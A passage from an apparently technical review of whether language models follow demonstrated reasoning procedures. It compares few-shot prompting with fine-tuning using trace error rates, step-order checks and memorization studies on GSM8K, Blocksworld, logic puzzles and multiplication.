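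People do not reliably reproduce the reference graphs either. Ribeiro and colleagues gave expert annotators 100 questions with their answers and asked them to write the graphs from scratch. The annotators' graphs scored far higher than the models' on ARC, AQUA-RAT and a set of law-school logic puzzles. But they scored lower on AQUA-RAT's algebra problems and the logic puzzles than on other tasks, mainly because an answer can have several good explanations.

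### Soundness as people judge it

Uesato and colleagues asked human annotators whether each step was correct, which comes closer to testing validity. All their own models came from the same 70-billion-parameter base model and used the same GSM8K problems. The models differed in whether they started from a five-example prompt or from supervised fine-tuning, and in the kind of feedback they received afterwards.

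Supervised fine-tuning counts as process-based in this study because the model is trained to imitate every step of a human solution. Reinforcement learning on final answers is outcome-based and needs less supervision, since a final answer is one to four tokens long and a full solution runs to hundreds.

The researchers also ran reinforcement learning with each kind of reward model. With the outcome reward model, the system writes 96 full solutions to a problem and trains on the one with the highest score. With the process reward model, it writes 96 candidates for the next step, keeps the best, and repeats this for up to 15 steps. The researchers trained the process reward model on human marks for 1,560 solutions.

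At test time, every model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. In majority voting, the system finds the most common answer and picks a random solution that reaches it. In reranking, a reward model weights the votes, and the system picks the highest-scoring solution with the winning answer. For each of ten combinations, annotators marked solutions to 200 problems that the model had answered correctly, with two annotators per solution.

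In the table, "answer RL" is reinforcement learning on final answers, and ORM and PRM are the outcome and process reward models. The low end of each range is the share of solutions in which both annotators found an error, and the high end is the share in which at least one did. The trace error rate is the average of these two shares.

| Model | Wrong answers | Trace error rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
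| PaLM-540B, few-shot | 25.6% | 14.0% | none given |
| Base, few-shot, voting | 41.5% | not scored | – |
| Few-shot start, answer RL, voting | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, voting | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, answer RL, voting | 20.2% | 12.1% | 4.6–19.6% |
| Few-shot start, answer RL, ORM reranking | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, ORM reranking | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
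| Supervised fine-tuning, PRM reranking | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |
| Few-shot start, RL and reranking with ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, RL and reranking with ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, RL and reranking with PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% | 0.5–7.1% |

The 19.8% trace error rate is for the model that wrote about Tyrion's face masks. Training on final answers had changed that model's weights, so it is also a fine-tuned model, and the figure is not the error rate of few-shot prompting. Comparing it with the 11.4% for supervised fine-tuning shows the effect of training a model on its own successful attempts instead of on human solutions.

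Uesato and colleagues report no trace score for plain few-shot prompting of the base model, which is the condition that would answer this section's question. However, when they trained from the few-shot start, they did not reuse solutions from early rounds, because many had trace errors that they didn't want the model to imitate. The earliest solutions came from the prompted model, which suggests that its right answers often came from flawed steps, but the researchers give no number.

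The only few-shot trace score is PaLM's 14.0%, which comes from earlier work on a model almost eight times as large. Supervised fine-tuning scored 11.4%, which is 2.6 points lower. The 11.4% is based on 200 solutions, so sampling error alone gives it a standard error of about 2 points, and the PaLM figure has its own uncertainty. The true difference could be zero, or fairly large in either direction.

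The wide ranges reflect how often the annotators disagreed. For the 19.8% model, both annotators faulted only about a quarter of the solutions that at least one faulted (7.9/31.7). Across the evaluation, they agreed on 87% of traces, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.34. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when most traces are fine, because two annotators who usually say "correct" will often agree by chance. They were much more consistent when marking the first mistake in the training solutions, with a kappa of 0.915. Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to mistakes being much subtler when the final answer is right.

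The 19.8% and 11.4% rates may reflect a real difference even though their ranges overlap. The ends of each range come from two standards of marking, so the models should be compared on the same standard. If a flaw counts only when both annotators see it, the rates are 7.9% and 4.8%, or about 16 and 10 solutions in 200, and the gap could easily be chance. If one annotator is enough, the rates are 31.7% and 18.0%, or about 63 and 36 solutions, and the gap is unlikely to be chance. The model trained from the few-shot start did worse on both standards, but how convincing the result is depends on whether to count flaws that only one annotator saw.

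Reward models made a larger difference than the starting point. Reranking with the outcome reward model cut the supervised model's trace error rate from 11.4% to 4.4%. This is surprising because annotators checked only solutions with right answers, and the reward model had been trained only on final-answer labels. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions about steps matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspect the model learned to check steps because recognizing a correct step is easier for it than working out the final answer internally. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps are less likely to lead to a wrong answer.

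The model that started from a few-shot prompt still had a trace error rate of 12.4% with reranking alone. When the outcome reward model also guided its training, the rate fell to 5.5%, close to that of the best supervised models. The only human-written solutions this model saw were the five in its starting prompt, so a few-shot start does not necessarily lead to flawed steps.

The cleaner steps did not clearly help on unfamiliar problems. On pre-algebra questions from another collection, the model that started from few-shot prompting and was then trained on final answers got 65.7% wrong, while the supervised model got 67.6% wrong.

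Annotators faulted the steps behind about 14% of PaLM's right answers on GSM8K. In *STREET*, the steps behind about 98% of GPT-3's right answers on the same dataset failed to match a reference graph. PaLM was the better model, but the gap is so large that most of it must come from the difference in marking methods.

### Errors inside a long computation

A trace can also contain an error and then return to correct values. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, looked for this in three tasks with a known algorithm: multiplying long numbers, solving logic-grid puzzles, and choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the largest sum. They represented each solution as a computation graph, in which each node is a value and its parents are the values the algorithm combines to get it. The models wrote out these values in a scratchpad.

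For each node, the researchers checked whether the value was correct and whether it followed from the values the model had written for its parents. A node is fully correct if it and all its ancestors pass both checks. A local error is a wrong computation from correct parent values. A propagation error is a correct computation from at least one wrong parent value. A restoration error is a correct value reached through a wrong computation.

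Here is an invented solution to 49 × 7 with every kind of node. The correct working is 9 × 7 = 63, write 3 and carry 6, then 28 + 6 = 34, which gives 343.

| What the model writes | Right value? | Follows from its parents? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 = 73 | no | no | local error |
| Write 3 | yes | yes | propagation error |
| Carry 7 | no | yes | propagation error |
| 4 × 7 = 28 | yes | yes | fully correct |
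| 28 + 7 = 34 | yes | no | restoration error |
| Join 34 and 3: 343 | yes | yes | none of the four |

The model added 28 and 7 incorrectly and got the value it would have reached without the first mistake, so the answer is right. The digit 3 is also right by luck, since 63 and 73 end in the same digit, but it counts as a propagation error because its parent is wrong. The definitions don't cover the last line, because its parents are right but steps before them are wrong.

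Dziri and colleagues compared these categories in GPT-4, prompted with a few worked scratchpads, and GPT-3, fine-tuned on scratchpads. They sorted the nodes into layers by the length of the longest chain of computation leading to each one. Both models showed broadly the same pattern. Nearly all nodes in the first layers were fully correct, but the share fell steeply towards zero in later layers. Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones, so the models could generally do single steps but not long chains of them. Restoration errors were frequent in the puzzles and the list problem.

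The similarity between few-shot GPT-4 and fine-tuned GPT-3 is weak evidence that prompting and fine-tuning have the same effect on how well models follow taught steps, because GPT-4 was the newer and stronger model. If it performed like fine-tuned GPT-3 only because it was stronger, fine-tuning may have helped considerably. The comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model.

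After fine-tuning on scratchpads, GPT-3 gave almost perfect answers to multiplication problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. GPT-4 was more accurate on most problem sizes with examples in the prompt than without them, but its accuracy also dropped to zero as the problems grew.

In the study, 82.3% of right answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size absent from training, had at least one error in the computation graph. The paper does not name the model, but it was probably the fine-tuned GPT-3, because scratchpad training stopped at three-digit by two-digit problems. If so, a fine-tuned model had the highest trace error rate in the three studies. The paper does not give the number of right answers, which may have been small because the model failed on most problems beyond its training sizes.

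Dziri and colleagues think that the model may have remembered products from its original training text, which would contain many multiplication questions and answers but few intermediate steps. Their own mathematics points to another contribution. Suppose a computation has *n* steps in a chain, each step goes wrong with probability *ε*, and a wrong value returns to the right one with probability *c* at each later step. If *s*ₙ is the probability that the value after *n* steps is right, then *s*₁ = 1 − *ε* and

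*s*ₙ = (1 − *ε*)*s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*(1 − *s*ₙ₋₁)

The paper treats *c* as an upper limit on recovery, which turns the equation into an upper bound. The probability of reaching the answer with no mistake at all is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, so the expected trace error rate is

1 − (1 − *ε*)ⁿ / *s*ₙ

With *ε* at 5% and *c* at 2%, that rate is under 1% for four steps, about 21% for twenty and about 60% for forty. As chains get longer, flawless chains become rare faster than right answers do, so a growing share of right answers comes from lucky recoveries. These percentages are only illustrative, because nobody measured *ε* and *c* for these models and real mistakes are not independent.

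### What differed besides the teaching

Model size cannot explain why GPT-3 matched fewer graphs than T5 on ARC, because GPT-3 was over 200 times larger and larger models normally do better. When Ribeiro and colleagues instead prompted Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model, ARC accuracy fell from 72.9% to 29.4% and graph similarity from 15.1% to 0.9%. Comparing models of similar size would, if anything, have widened T5's lead in matching graphs on ARC.

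The amount of data is a more plausible explanation. Fine-tuned models in these studies learned from hundreds or thousands of worked solutions, while prompted models saw about five. T5 matched the reference best on SCONE, which had by far the most training examples and the most formulaic steps. A model that has seen thousands of solutions generated by the same program has had far more chances to learn how that program orders and words its steps. The advantage might therefore come from the number of examples, regardless of whether they are in the prompt or the training set.

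Prompts also had a length limit. Graphs take a lot of text, so for some tasks Ribeiro and colleagues could not fit even five examples, which they suggest is one reason GPT-3 failed on SCONE. Results also varied with the examples chosen, so a single few-shot score reflects the particular prompt as much as prompting in general. When they replaced the usual prompt with one example from each of the five tasks, GPT-3's accuracy on ARC rose from 72.9% to 88.1%, and its similarity per right answer rose from about 21% to 29%. On GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 7.0%.

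Strict matching favors fine-tuned models, because thousands of training solutions teach the expected format and order of work better than a handful of examples in a prompt can. *STREET* compares GSM8K steps by the set of numbers in them, so "48/2 = 24" gives 48, 2 and 24. A model that writes "half of 48 is 24" gives only 48 and 24, so its step doesn't match. In *Faith and Fate*, a node missing from the reference graph counts as having a wrong value, so a valid shortcut or a different order of work can look like an error.

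In an extreme case, *Show Your Work* (2021) gave models three examples of how to trace a short Python program line by line and asked them to trace another. The last line of each example trace stored the result in a variable called `output`, but the prompted models kept using `v0`, the result's name inside the function. The original scoring rule looked for `output`, so few-shot accuracy was roughly zero, and the researchers changed the rule to check the value of `v0`. Whether the models had followed the taught procedure depends on whether the variable's name is part of it. The original rule is right for someone who needs output in a fixed format, but badly misleading for someone who wants to know whether the model can carry out the steps.

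Trace error rates are also hard to compare between models because they cover only the problems each model got right. In Uesato and colleagues' study, the prompted base model answered 58.5% of problems correctly, and the supervised model answered 77.7%. If the supervised model's extra successes were mostly on longer problems, which have more steps to get wrong, they could push its trace error rate above the base model's even if it made fewer errors on every problem both could solve.

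The methods of choosing a solution also differed. In *STREET*, T5 searched among several candidate continuations, while GPT-3 always took the most probable next token. Uesato and colleagues' prompted model got 77.7% of answers wrong with one randomly sampled solution and 41.5% with a vote among 96. They do not report how voting affected the steps, so it is hard to infer one method's trace score from the other's.

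### Holding the model fixed

A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 study that compares few-shot prompting with fine-tuning using the same model and examples and also scores the steps. In the closest match, *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B both with examples in the prompt and after fine-tuning. They used the same models in both conditions but not the same examples, since they fine-tuned on about 12,700 problems.

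The table shows Llama's answer accuracy. The training problems also came from FLD and PrOntoQA, though the PrOntoQA test used longer proofs than the training set. The other two collections were new to the model.

| Test | Few-shot | Fine-tuned on natural-language solutions |
|---|---|---|
| FLD | 41.0% | 67.5% |
| PrOntoQA | 48.9% | 99.6% |
| FOLIO | 46.5% | 57.1% |
| Multi-LogiEval | 59.4% | 71.3% |

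With the same model, fine-tuning gave more right answers on every test, including those from collections outside the training set. The few-shot result on PrOntoQA is no better than guessing between true and false, and lower than the 64.6% that Llama scored with no examples. Fine-tuning also raised Qwen's score on FLD from 53.2% to 71.0%, but on Multi-LogiEval only from 61.3% to 64.3%, and Qwen's best score on FOLIO came from a method without fine-tuning.

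These scores measure only final answers, so they don't show whether the models followed the taught steps. Zhou and colleagues offer a way to grade steps without a reference proof. A language model judges whether each step is valid and whether it applies only one rule, and a program checks whether any later step uses its conclusion. A solution passes a test only if all its steps pass. This method doesn't penalize a model for solving the problem differently, but a model could still pass with a procedure quite unlike the taught one.

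They also found that the style of the training solutions affects the steps. Models trained on ordinary prose tended to write more redundant steps and to apply several rules at once. Models trained on solutions in logical symbols wrote cleaner steps that applied one rule each, but they generalized less well than the prose-trained models. Fine-tuned models can therefore differ considerably in how they write steps, so the result of a comparison with few-shot prompting could depend on which training style the researchers choose.

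Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning are hard to compare on the same examples because they suit different amounts of data. At 200 tokens each, Uesato and colleagues' 7,118 training solutions would take up about 1.4 million tokens in a prompt. Fine-tuning on only five solutions is possible but may teach the model very little. A fair study would therefore need to give both methods the same sets of examples, in several sizes from a handful to as many as the prompt can hold. It could also include the examples in the fine-tuned model's prompt, to test whether showing the model the procedure matters once training has changed its weights.

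Such a study would grade only the problems that both versions solved and would score validity and adherence separately. It would also need more annotated solutions than the early work had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between trace error rates of 11% and 20% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 250 right answers from each version, if the two sets were independent. For a difference between 10% and 15%, they would need nearly 700 from each. Using the same problems for both versions could reduce those numbers, but annotator disagreement as frequent as in Uesato and colleagues' study would increase them.

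## Why would a few-shot model leave the procedure it was shown?

A few-shot model may depart from the procedure shown in its prompt for several reasons. It may use the examples only to identify which familiar task to do, or it may copy their surface form without picking up the method. It may be able to find the answer without the steps, or it may be unable to carry out a long or unfamiliar procedure. The prompt may also specify a short answer. These reasons can overlap, and most of the experiments are relevant to more than one of them.

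### Right answers in the wrong order

*Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) describes teaching models three strategies from automated theorem proving, the branch of AI in which programs search for formal proofs. The study used 300 PrOntoQA problems that take one to three steps and include irrelevant statements and rules that are false in the real world. The prompts explained each strategy in words and illustrated it with fragments rather than complete solved problems, so the method closely resembles few-shot prompting but is not a pure case of it.

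The earlier problem, whether Rex the cat is an animal, illustrates the strategies. A bottom-up solver starts from the fact that Rex is a cat and concludes that he is a carnivore, and then that he is an animal. A top-down solver starts from the question and reasons that Rex is an animal if he is a carnivore, and a carnivore if he is a cat, which he is. The third strategy, magic sets, first works backwards to find the relevant rules, which excludes the rule that every cat is a climber, and then works forwards using only those rules.

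The researchers scored the answer, the presence of every required step, and the order of the steps separately.

| Model | Top-down: right answer | Top-down: all steps present | Top-down: order followed | Bottom-up: order followed | Magic sets: order followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 98.7% | 96.0% | 45.7% | 94.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.0% | 97.3% | 72.0% | 99.7% | 94.0% |
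| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 94.7% | 96.0% | 79.3% | 96.3% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 93.3% | 90.0% | 68.0% | 97.3% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.0% | 99.7% | 96.7% | 100% | – |

With the top-down prompt, GPT-4 answered 296 of the 300 problems correctly but followed the strategy in only about 137. The paper describes the step percentages as shares of the right answers, but they fit shares of all 300 problems better. Claude's 79.33% matches 238 out of 300, and no whole number out of its 284 right answers gives that figure. On either reading, GPT-4 did not follow the taught strategy in about 54% of its right answers. It included every required step in 288 responses, so at least 147 right answers had all the steps but in the wrong order.

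To check the order, McGinness and Baumgartner compare two lists. One is the reference, which for Rex and the bottom-up strategy would be:

```
1. Rex is a cat.
2. Every cat is a carnivore.
3. Rex is a carnivore.
4. Every carnivore is an animal.
5. Rex is an animal.
```

The other list has the facts and rules found in the model's response. The program goes through the response one statement at a time. If a statement matches the first one left in the reference, the program crosses both off. Otherwise, it discards the model's statement and moves on. The response passes if the program crosses off the whole reference before the response runs out. For the top-down strategy, the reference runs backwards, and for magic sets it runs backwards and then forwards.

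This test ignores anything extra, so a response can pass with false or useless statements in between. It can also fail a response over a trivial difference. Suppose a model writes "Every cat is a carnivore. Rex is a cat. So Rex is a carnivore." The program looks for the fact first and discards the rule on the way, so it never finds the rule. Something similar happened to Claude 3 Opus. An earlier paper, *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025), reported that it very rarely followed the bottom-up strategy, because it consistently wrote the rules before the facts. The later paper puts the rate at 96.3%, apparently for the same responses, since the accuracy and average length match. The higher figure seems fairer, because the prompt had told models to list the rules first.

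Extracting the statements from ordinary English is also difficult. The earlier work used a general language-processing tool. For the later paper, the researchers wrote 118 search patterns and reviewed 835 responses by hand, which should have removed many of the errors.

McGinness and Baumgartner attribute the low top-down scores to models' preference for reasoning forwards. Each forward step writes down a new fact that the next step can use, while a top-down solver has to keep track of the paths it has tried and go back when one fails. But GPT-4 scored 96.3% on magic sets, which begin with a backward pass. As the paper describes its test, any response that passes for magic sets contains the complete top-down sequence and would pass for that strategy too, so the model could evidently write the steps in backward order. It seems more likely that GPT-4 fell back on its usual order when the prompt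 allowed it, and that the magic-set prompt constrained the order more.

The choice of prompts may have contributed. In the first study of the series, *Steamroller Problems*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2024) tried between two and ten prompts for each strategy and kept the one that produced the most right answers. The later studies reused those prompts. With another wording, the model might have given fewer right answers but followed the procedure more closely.

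The same study found a correlation below 0.3 between correct reasoning and a correct answer for all three models it covered, and close to zero in half the cases. McGinness and Baumgartner call this alarming. For GPT-4, it is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that is nearly always right leaves little for the reasoning to correlate with. If a share *p* of answers is right and a smaller share *q* of traces follows the strategy, the correlation cannot exceed

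√[*q*(1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *q*))]

Averaged over the three strategies, the later figures for GPT-4 are *p* = 0.96 and *q* = 0.79, which give a maximum correlation of about 0.39 even if every trace that followed the strategy ended in a right answer. The maximum is much higher for the two weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini-Pro, which were right only 56% to 77% of the time with these strategies, so a low correlation for them suggests that the written steps and the answer had little to do with each other. The 2024 models showed weak to medium positive correlations.

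### Examples that only name a familiar task

If examples mainly show a model which task to do, it shouldn't matter much whether their reasoning is correct. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) includes a test of this with GPT-4-Turbo on two tasks. In one, a coin starts heads up, several people either flip it or don't, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. In the other, the model joins the last letters of a list of words, so that "Craig Alice" gives "ge".

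| Prompt | Coin flips | Last letters |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 56.4% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 95.7% | 52.5% |
| Examples with correct steps | 98.9% | 51.1% |
| Examples with incorrect steps | 96.8% | 48.2% |

Examples with incorrect steps kept about 95% of the improvement on coin flips and 93% on last letters. Stechly and colleagues also cite *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) as finding that the correctness of the demonstrated steps has little effect on performance. In their own results, a single phrase with no examples did as well as the correct examples on last letters and nearly as well on coin flips. GPT-4-Turbo could apparently do both tasks already and needed only a prompt to write out its working.

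The experiment scored only answers, so it doesn't show that the model's own steps were wrong. GPT-4-Turbo may have ignored the faulty examples and reasoned correctly, in which case it was right to leave the procedure it was shown. This is a reason to be careful about using adherence to measure quality, since a model that copied the faulty examples would have scored higher on adherence and lower on answers.

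Both tasks are easy to describe and need no special method, so the results don't show that the content of examples never matters. On a stacking puzzle that GPT-4 was bad at, the phrase "Let's think step by step" gave 5.0% right answers, while examples with the right steps gave 59.3%.

### Copying the surface of the examples

The stacking puzzle comes from Blocksworld, a standard test for planning programs in which a hand moves one block at a time until the blocks match a goal. In the easiest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack, so the solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given. Stechly and colleagues showed models how to build stacks of two or three blocks, then asked for stacks of up to 20 and used a program to check every plan.

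The prompts varied in how general their examples were. One showed only how to build a stack from blocks on the table. Another showed how to solve any Blocksworld problem by taking all the existing stacks apart and then building the required ones. A third went through example plans action by action, explaining why each action was allowed and what it changed. The results table gives the share of 261 stacking problems that each model solved.

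| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Stacking examples, plans only | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Stacking examples with steps | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |
| General method with steps | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Each action explained | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |

The steps in the stacking examples helped, because the same type of example without them did little or nothing for GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo. But whichever prompt the researchers used, accuracy dropped drastically as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. The taught method is the same at any height, so a solver that had learned it would keep picking up the next block and putting it on top until the stack was finished.

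Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns and do not learn general procedures from examples. The drop in accuracy as stacks get taller is good evidence for this. Their evidence from comparing general and specific prompts is weaker. They write that only the most specific prompt kept close to the full improvement, but GPT-4 lost just eight points with the general method, and Claude did better with it than with the stacking examples. The prompt that explained each action did badly, but it is a poor test of whether models can generalize a procedure, because it shows how to check that an action is allowed but not how to choose the next one.

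A further result supports their conclusion. The researchers sampled five plans per problem from GPT-4-Turbo and Claude and took the most common, but for most problems all five plans were different. The stacking method the models were taught gives only one plan for a given goal, so at most one of the five could have come from following it correctly.

The last-letter task shows more directly what the models copied. As the lists of words grew longer, accuracy fell back to the level of prompts without steps. GPT-4-Turbo's responses still contained the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. It still imitated the form of a solution but no longer followed the method. It also did worse when the task changed slightly. With worked examples, it scored 51% on last letters but 27% when asked for the last vowel of each word, and 26% when the letter to take moved one place further along with each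 new word. These versions are harder to carry out, though, so some of the drop may be due to difficulty rather than unfamiliarity.

Accuracy stayed high only on coin flips, where GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes with up to four people and first fell below 90% at 31. The procedure amounts to counting flips and checking whether the total is odd or even, so this result supports the idea that models can extend a demonstrated procedure if it is simple enough.

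In most of these cases, the answer is also wrong. They are still relevant to right answers, because a model that gets a stack of three right by matching the examples would look exactly like one that had learned to stack.

### Losing track of a long procedure

A model might understand the procedure but make a mistake at some step. In *Faith and Fate*, GPT-4's accuracy on long multiplications fell as one would expect if such mistakes accumulated. Stechly and colleagues tried to rule this out using nested arithmetic expressions such as 3/(9 − (5 + 1)), with up to 29 operations and every intermediate result between 1 and 9, so only 118 different single operations can occur. Five models, including GPT-4-Turbo, got all 118 right when asked one at a time, but even with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo solved only 50.4% of the full expressions.

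The models could perform every operation the algorithm needs, but this doesn't justify the researchers' inference that they had failed to learn the algorithm itself. In a long expression, a solver also has to find the innermost bracket, replace it with its value and copy everything else correctly, and the single-operation test covers none of this. If a model made a copying error in just 3% of steps, it would complete 20 steps without one only about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰).

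Their conclusion doesn't easily explain why accuracy with worked examples rose from 50.4% to 69.3% when the prompt also stated that every intermediate result is a single digit. The added sentence gives the model a way to notice some wrong results without teaching it the algorithm. That would help a model that knows what to do but sometimes slips. The sentence might also steer a guess towards plausible values, so the result doesn't show whether the model was slipping or guessing.

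### Answering without the steps

Some problems are short enough for a model to solve without writing anything down. When McGinness and Baumgartner gave GPT-4 the logic problems with no instructions, it usually replied with just "True" or "False", and its replies averaged about two tokens. It was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked to explain its thinking step by step, it was right 75% of the time, a difference that could be noise. So even when GPT-4 wrote out steps for these problems, its answers did not depend entirely on them.

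This ability shrinks quickly as problems get longer. Tang, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Path Prompting in LLMs*, rewrote GSM8K problems with new numbers and stories so that remembered answers wouldn't help. They then asked Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B for short answers, with no worked examples in the prompts. Both are general chat models that developers had already trained to write out their steps.

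| Added to the problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| "A simple answer will do." | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| "Please respond as concisely as you can." | 67.7% | 93.4% |
| "Answer in the briefest way you can." | 38.7% | 93.1% |
| "Answer directly, no thinking required." | 38.6% | 87.0% |
| "Please only provide the final answer." | 38.4% | 46.3% |

When asked for only the final answer, the models still solved about 70% of two-step problems. Accuracy fell by more than 40 points on problems with three or more steps. Llama sometimes wrote out its steps anyway, which may account for its high scores in the middle rows. To prevent this, Tang and colleagues started each response with "The answer is", so that the model had to continue with a number. Both models then solved fewer than 10% of the six-step problems.

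The answers the models gave without steps were partly guesses. Tang and colleagues turned the problems into multiple-choice questions and presented each in all 24 orders of the options. When asked to be brief, both models favored option B. Llama gave a consistent answer in at least half of the orders on about 80% of questions, but in all 24 orders on only about 20%. When the models were not asked to be brief, the order made little difference.

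The models could still reason. In tests on the original GSM8K, Tang and colleagues used a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) to tell the model to apologize for not giving a simple reply and then work through the problem. Qwen's accuracy rose from 41.7% to 95.4%, even though the user still asked for a short answer.

A few-shot prompt that shows full solutions but also asks for a brief reply gives the model two conflicting instructions. Tang and colleagues did not test that combination, but their results suggest that which instruction a model follows depends on the model and on small differences in wording. A missing step in such a case is weak evidence that the model failed to learn the procedure, because it may have left the step out to keep the reply brief, as the user asked.

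### Examples for models that already reason at length

Most of the results so far concern models that write short solutions unless told otherwise. Developers now commonly train models to reason at length before they answer. Such a model already has its own way of working through a problem, and it may use that instead of the procedure in a worked example.

DeepSeek, the company that makes the R1 reasoning models, has warned that few-shot examples might harm such models' performance. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, tested this on mathematics problems using smaller models derived from R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows results for two of these models, with five examples in each few-shot prompt. MATH and AIME24 are collections of competition problems, and AIME24 is the harder one.

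| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion, question only | 82.7% | 42.3% | 10.0% |
| 32 billion, "Let's think step by step" | 92.0% | 75.6% | 13.3% |
| 32 billion, five examples | 83.2% | 79.0% | 43.3% |
| 8 billion, question only | 78.2% | 64.3% | 36.7% |
| 8 billion, "Let's think step by step" | 79.4% | 68.4% | 3.3% |
| 8 billion, five examples | 69.1% | 66.7% | 23.3% |

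Examples helped the larger model a lot on the harder collections, but they hurt the 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and AIME24. On MATH, the phrase alone gave the larger model about 90% of the improvement it got from the examples, so the examples may have done little more there than get it to start reasoning. On AIME24, the larger model improved a lot with the examples but hardly at all with the phrase alone.

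The improvements probably overstate what examples do in normal use, because the comparison starts from a weak baseline. Ge and colleagues gave the models a bare "Question" and "Answer" template and always took the most probable next token. With only the question, some responses had fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning, while on AIME24 the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 414 "reflections" (phrases such as "Wait") per problem. A response with hundreds of these has probably fallen into a loop. Five examples cut the average to 2.6, so part of the gain may come from stopping the loops rather than from teaching mathematics.

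The examples did change how the models wrote. On MATH, the correct few-shot solutions clustered at around 100 tokens, which Ge and colleagues attribute to the models imitating the examples. A short worked example can therefore lead a model to write a short solution. One example also seems to be enough. On AIME24, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% with one example and 43.3% with five. Ge and colleagues describe one example as the best number in general, but they report scores for different numbers of examples only on AIME24. That collection appears to have 30 problems, so the gap between the two scores is four problems.

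They did not check whether the models followed the demonstrated method or only imitated its length and style. McGinness and Baumgartner's results suggest that reasoning models can follow a strategy closely when the task is simple. DeepSeek-R1 kept to the top-down order in 96.7% of problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept to each strategy in about 99% or more. But R1 wrote about 2,200 tokens per top-down problem, compared with GPT-4's 250. The matching program ignores extra statements, so R1's longer responses had many more chances to contain the required steps in the right order. Some of its higher score may therefore reflect length alone.

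## Does fine-tuning on worked solutions make a model reason by them?

Fine-tuning on worked solutions trains a model to write similar solutions, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will use the steps to get the answer. Training rewards the model for predicting each token well, and the model can often predict the answer in more than one way.

### What the loss leaves open

Supervised fine-tuning raises the sum of the log probabilities of the solution's tokens. Researchers usually put a minus sign in front of this sum and call it the loss, which training lowers. With *x* for the problem and *y*ₜ for the token at position *t* of the solution, the loss has one part for the steps and one for the answer:

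loss = − Σ(*t* in steps) log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, earlier tokens) − Σ(*t* in answer) log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, earlier tokens)

The solution to the baker's problem was "4 × 6 = 24 rolls baked. 24 − 9 = 15 rolls left. Answer: 15". If every number, word and symbol is one token, the solution has 19 tokens, so it adds 19 terms to the loss. Only the last term is for the final answer. If the model gives the final 15 a probability of 0.95, that term is −log 0.95, or about 0.05. At a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.69.

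The model could predict the important numbers in several ways:

| Token | Ways to predict it |
|---|---|
| 24, after "4 × 6 =" | multiply, or remember this solution |
| 15, after "24 − 9 =" | subtract 9 from the 24 in the text, work the whole problem out internally, or remember this solution |
| 15, after "Answer:" | copy the 15 from the step before, or use any of the ways above |

The loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in the solution, so two models that predict 15 equally well have the same loss, however they do it. During training, the model predicts each token from the given solution up to that point, not from its own attempt. The correct 24 therefore always comes before the first 15, and a model that subtracts 9 from 24 makes the same prediction as one that has memorized the 15. If someone changed the 24 to 25, the first model would write 16 and the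 second would still write 15, but the training data contains no such cases.

The loss somewhat favors using the steps, because on a problem the model hasn't memorized, subtracting 9 from a number already in the text is easier than doing the whole calculation at once. This advantage shrinks when the model sees the same few solutions many times, because it can then memorize them. Some researchers have trained for as many as fifty passes over the same data.

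### Memorized puzzles and scrambled steps

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses Knights and Knaves puzzles to measure how much a fine-tuned model relies on memory. Knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which from what they say. If *B*ᵢ means that person *i* is a knight and *S*ᵢ is that person's statement, the solution must make *B*ᵢ and *S*ᵢ both true or both false for every person.

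In an invented puzzle, Ann says "Ben is a knave", and Ben says "We are both knights". If Ben were a knight, Ann would be one too, but then her statement would be false. So Ben is a knave and Ann is a knight. Now suppose Ben says "At least one of us is a knight" instead. If he were lying, both would be knaves, but then Ann's statement would be true. So Ben is a knight and Ann is a knave. The same method now gives the opposite answer, so a model that had only memorized the first puzzle would probably get the second one wrong.

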